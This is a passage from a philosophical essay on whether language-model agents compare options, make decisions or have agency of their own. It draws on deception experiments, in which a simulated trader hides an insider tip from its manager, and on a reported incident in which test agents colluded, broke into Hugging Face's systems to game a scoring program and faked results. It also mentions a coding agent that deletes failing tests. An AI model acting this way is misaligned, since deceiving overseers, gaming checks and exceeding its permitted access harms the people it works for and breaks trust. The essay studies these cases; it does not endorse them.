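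People are inconsistent too, and experiments can investigate whether a network responds to reasons. List makes this point about beliefs, citing Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that states which work like beliefs could develop in a model because they help it predict text. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He describes a network that learns to predict the next token of human text and says that sampling plays no part in this. But companies also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on whole answers that the models have sampled. This wouldn't give a model's states meaning for the model itself, but it allows the model's probabilities to reflect which answers worked as well as what people tend to write.

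Keshet's and List's positions are less opposed than they look. Keshet uses "free will" only for whatever responsibility requires, while List thinks responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought. So a machine could have free will in List's sense and still not be responsible in Keshet's.

### Likelihood and value

Suppose a user asks a model to deal with a hotel booking that clashes with a wedding. The model has written "I will", and the network assigns probabilities to three possible next words.

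| Next word | Probability | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| "keep" | 0.6 | £120 |
| "cancel" | 0.3 | £40 |
| "move" | 0.1 | £15 |

If the program always takes the most likely word, "keep", the user pays £120. If it samples, she pays 0.6 × 120 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 15 = £85.50 on average. A system that compared the three outcomes by cost would write "move", and she would pay £15. The probabilities do rank the words, but "keep" may come first only because people write it more often in messages like this one.

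The two rankings could agree. If a company trained the model on thousands of bookings and rewarded cheap results, the probabilities might become 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. This wouldn't show that the model works out the costs when it answers, since training may have given it a direct response to such requests, like an entry in Robot 2's table. We could test this by telling the model that the hotel now charges £150 to move a booking. Cancelling would then be cheapest, so a model that compares costs should favour "cancel". If "move" stays at 0.8, the model isn't taking the fee into account.

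We also can't infer the ranking from one answer, because even in the original example the model would write "move" one time in ten. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, measured how often this matters by giving two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a factual record and asking them yes-or-no questions about it. When the sampling settings left the false answer possible, about one in five sampled answers was false, sometimes even when the model had ranked the true answer higher. Someone reading only the transcript might have thought the model preferred to lie.

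A network that ranks a false answer first may simply have got the question wrong. Shkolnikov therefore asks whether the network favours the falsehood because of what it would gain. That question is about value, and the probabilities alone are not enough to answer it.

### One computation, a chain of thought or a whole system

A language model's network runs once for each token. A single run might compare options, since Leela's chess network seems to do so in at least some positions. But the run produces only probabilities, and a separate rule then picks the token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sampling will pick one of the two less probable tokens four times in ten on average.

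A single run is also unlikely to contain a lasting decision. Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and the text determines the network's state, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%. When he let a model choose openly and kept its choice in the text, its later preference matched that choice about 99% of the time.

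For Mele, someone who has decided to do something is settled on doing it. A model can favour the same option in every run without writing anything down, but if its choice could have gone either way, it can't be settled on that choice until the choice is recorded in the text or some other memory. A whole chain of thought is therefore a better candidate than a single run for decisions that take several steps. It can contain two options, an evaluation of each and a verdict, although the experiments on written reasoning found that the verdict doesn't always control what the model does.

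The largest candidate is a model together with its tools, its memory and the program that runs it. The program may call the model hundreds of times, feed results back to it and reject work that fails a check, so the comparison may take place in the model, the program or both. List thinks that free will would belong to the whole system and not to the computer, just as it belongs to a person and not to a brain. That is reasonable, but someone who has to control the system still needs to know which part does what. Shkolnikov suggests testing this by removing the surrounding program. If the model then stops pursuing the task, its persistence came from the program. If it continues, that proves little, because even a model with no goal keeps producing text until it produces the token that ends it.

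Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that language models are decision-makers. On this view, a model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday is only playing the part of someone who chooses, since it has no interest in seafood or good weather. This seems right when a model only gives advice, because the person who books the flight makes the decision. It seems less right when the model can book the flight itself, although Wang holds that such a model works in much the same way as one that only advises.

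Wang accepts the planning software of a self-driving car as a decision-maker. The planner scores each possible path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other objectives, and takes the path with the best score. But engineers chose the weights, and the car doesn't care about comfort, just as a language model doesn't care about seafood. A more important difference is that we know the planner scores the paths it could take, but we usually don't know whether a language model does anything similar. Wang also points out that a planner with a single score can never find a choice hard in the way the student torn between music and physics does. This limits what the planner can detect about its options, but it still compares them.

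### A thermostat, a chess engine and two agents

The two requirements and List's test give different results for some familiar machines.

| Machine | Does it compare options by outcome? | Does the comparison settle what it does? | Does it pass List's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat that turns the heating on below 19°C | No | No, because there is no comparison | No |
| Chess engine that scores moves and plays the best | Yes | Yes | No |
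| Language-model agent that writes one plan and carries it out | Unknown without further tests | Unknown without further tests | Possibly |
| Language-model agent that simulates several plans and carries out the best | Yes, as a whole system | Yes | Possibly |

The thermostat checks one reading against a limit and doesn't represent leaving the heating off as an option. A more complex controller could predict the temperature and the fuel bill with the heating on and with it off, then carry out the option with the better predicted result. It would meet both requirements even though it only controls a boiler.

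The third row covers many of the agents people now use. We can't tell from their fluent plans whether they considered alternatives. An agent's log might contain two plans and a reason for preferring one, but we would have to change the agent's evaluation of one plan to find out whether it really compared them and whether the comparison affected its behaviour.

### Responding to changed consequences

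Suppose a company finds that its coding agent deletes tests that the software fails. If the agent does this because it expects a higher score, the company could stop counting deleted tests as passed and tell the agent so. The agent should then stop deleting them, though it may look for another way to raise its score. If training has instead given it something like a habit, it will keep deleting tests even when it has nothing to gain, and the company will have to retrain it. Knowing whether the agent compares outcomes would help the company choose a remedy.

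Shkolnikov looked for this kind of sensitivity in a simulation. A trading system called Alpha trades on a confidential tip, and its manager, Amy, later asks whether it had inside information. The models leaned more towards hiding the tip when Amy didn't already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This is what we would expect from a system that considers what a lie would achieve, since a lie can't mislead someone who knows the truth. But the difference depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the wording was positive, and only 8 points and 1 point when it was negative.

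In another test, the prompt told Alpha to maximise its returns, and Shkolnikov varied whether hiding the tip would keep the profits or lose them. An agent that followed the instruction should have become less inclined to hide the tip when hiding it would lose the profits. But with positively worded questions, the instruction increased Gemma's inclination to hide it by 12 points when this kept the profits and by 3 points when it lost them, and Qwen's by 9 and 4 points. The models may have been imitating a greedy trader without working out which choice would make more money. Shkolnikov treats the result as exploratory because his checks suggested that the models hadn't properly registered the payoffs. They may have compared the outcomes but misunderstood them.

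### What the records of an attack show about motives

Overseers can seldom run experiments like these before something goes wrong, and afterwards they often have to rely on what the system wrote. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why.

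METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had other AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and an agent could have more than one reason.

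| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the program that scored the test | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help the other agents | 21 |

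At least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the first two reasons, because 97 + 89 − 100 = 86, so we can't tell from the counts which of the two made an agent join. The classifiers also tried to identify each agent's main motive, and chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to separate and that nobody had time to check the classifications carefully. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

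One mistake the agents made is better evidence than the counts. Early on, they found a way to produce the answers the test required without solving the tasks. They could have passed by submitting these answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found them, so they put enormous effort into getting round that check. Their behaviour fits what they expected to happen if they submitted the answers, not what would have happened. Robot 3 does the same when it plans a route without knowing that a bridge has collapsed.

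Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. These concerns seldom changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, but carried on because it reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Its deliberation may still have controlled its behaviour, because an agent that weighs a rule against a goal and puts the goal first has acted on that comparison. In a few cases, the concerns do seem to have changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part. Another considered emailing a dataset's owner to request access, but asked the other agents first and dropped the idea when one of them objected.

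To show that a stated reason controlled an agent, we would have to remove the reason and run the agent again. In this case, investigators could truthfully tell new copies of the agents that the scoring program doesn't check how they find their answers. If worry about the check drove the original agents, far fewer of the copies should attack anyone. METR couldn't try this with the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated the model, and even OpenAI's own researchers had no access to it.

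The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the other model involved in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR found no case of it lying but couldn't rule this out. Agents had also faked results in at least 7% of the transcripts, although the ones METR found were small and obvious tests.

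The investigation did not cover how training contributed. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took on work for one another so readily. If so, their talk of helping peers may describe a trained response more than a conclusion they reached at the time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR estimates that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

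### Whose objective it is

Even if an experiment showed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scoring program, someone could object that this objective wasn't their own. Shkolnikov (September 2026) makes this argument about deception. He defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and he knows of no deception experiment that has established agency in a language model. A model's response depends on its training, its input and chance. If the training or the prompt supplied the objective, we can explain the model's behaviour without supposing that it has any objective of its own.

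His simulated trader shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on what the prompt supplies. One version of the prompt gave Alpha the objective of keeping its profits and explained that an honest report would forfeit them, but left the model to work out a tactic for itself. Another version also told Alpha to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. This extra instruction made Gemma about 48 percentage points more likely to hide the tip, and Qwen about 24 points more likely.

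Shkolnikov applies the same reasoning to the Hugging Face incident. The task supplied the objective, and the surrounding program kept calling the model until it reached a stopping point that someone else had set. He concludes that the incident is strong evidence of capability and risk, but not of malicious or deceptive agency in the models. His conclusion about malice seems fair, but the task's instructions also told the agents to use only one intended method. The agents pursued the goal without following that restriction, so the instructions can't fully explain their behaviour. Training may explain the rest, but METR didn't investigate that.

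If an objective that came from outside a system can't be the system's own, people have very few objectives of their own, because theirs come from genes, upbringing and other people. Shkolnikov allows that a bacterium or a Venus flytrap can have agency, because its surroundings don't fully determine its internal state. But the flytrap's objectives came from evolution, and a prompt doesn't fully determine a trained network's internal state either.

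A better test, which he also mentions, is whether an objective persists when the prompt and situation change. If an agent tried to fool scoring programs in unrelated tasks, even when nobody had asked it for a high score, its developers would have to treat this as the agent's objective, wherever it came from. If it did so only in one test with one set of instructions, they could probably solve the problem by changing the test.

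Neither the comparison requirement nor the control requirement says that an agent must care about the objective it pursues. A buyer who compares suppliers by her employer's criteria and signs with the cheapest has made a decision, even if she doesn't care what the company pays. An AI agent could likewise decide how to pursue an objective that isn't its own.

### Responsibility and moral status

Keshet concludes that responsibility for what language models do stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. List's view currently leads to a similar conclusion, because he thinks responsibility requires moral thought as well as free will. Animals, in his view, may have free will without being morally responsible. So even if an AI agent decided to break into a company's systems, it wouldn't follow that the agent should be held responsible for the break-in instead of the people who built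 and ran the agent.

The law could still treat an AI system as a legal person if that were useful. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that legal personhood serves practical purposes, such as structuring liability and making long-term contracts possible. It compares AI systems with companies, trusts and states, which have legal agency without being conscious. Courts wouldn't have to settle whether the system compares options. But a victim would gain little from a claim against an agent with no money, unless somebody had to provide funds or insurance for it.

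Whether an agent compares options matters more to the people who are responsible for it. Nobody can list in advance every way that such an agent might find to reach its goal, so a company that forbids specific harmful actions also needs to limit what the agent can access.

Agency might also give a system moral status, which would mean that people could wrong it. According to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), some theories allow a being without consciousness to matter morally because of its agency or desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that we should reconsider how we treat AI systems because we can't be sure that they lack wellbeing, though it acknowledges that this conclusion is threatened if wellbeing requires consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Ladak, who concluded in 2024 that AI systems with sufficiently complex preferences and goals may have moral standing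 whether or not they are conscious. It also cites Gunkel, who argued in 2023 that moral status doesn't rest on any particular property.

If agency is enough for moral status, it must be a richer kind of agency than the two requirements describe. Robot 3 meets both, but hardly anyone would think we wrong it by switching it off halfway through a delivery. It prefers 14 minutes to 16 only in the sense that its program selects the smaller number. A theory based on desires would have to explain what else a system needs before getting what it selects matters to it.
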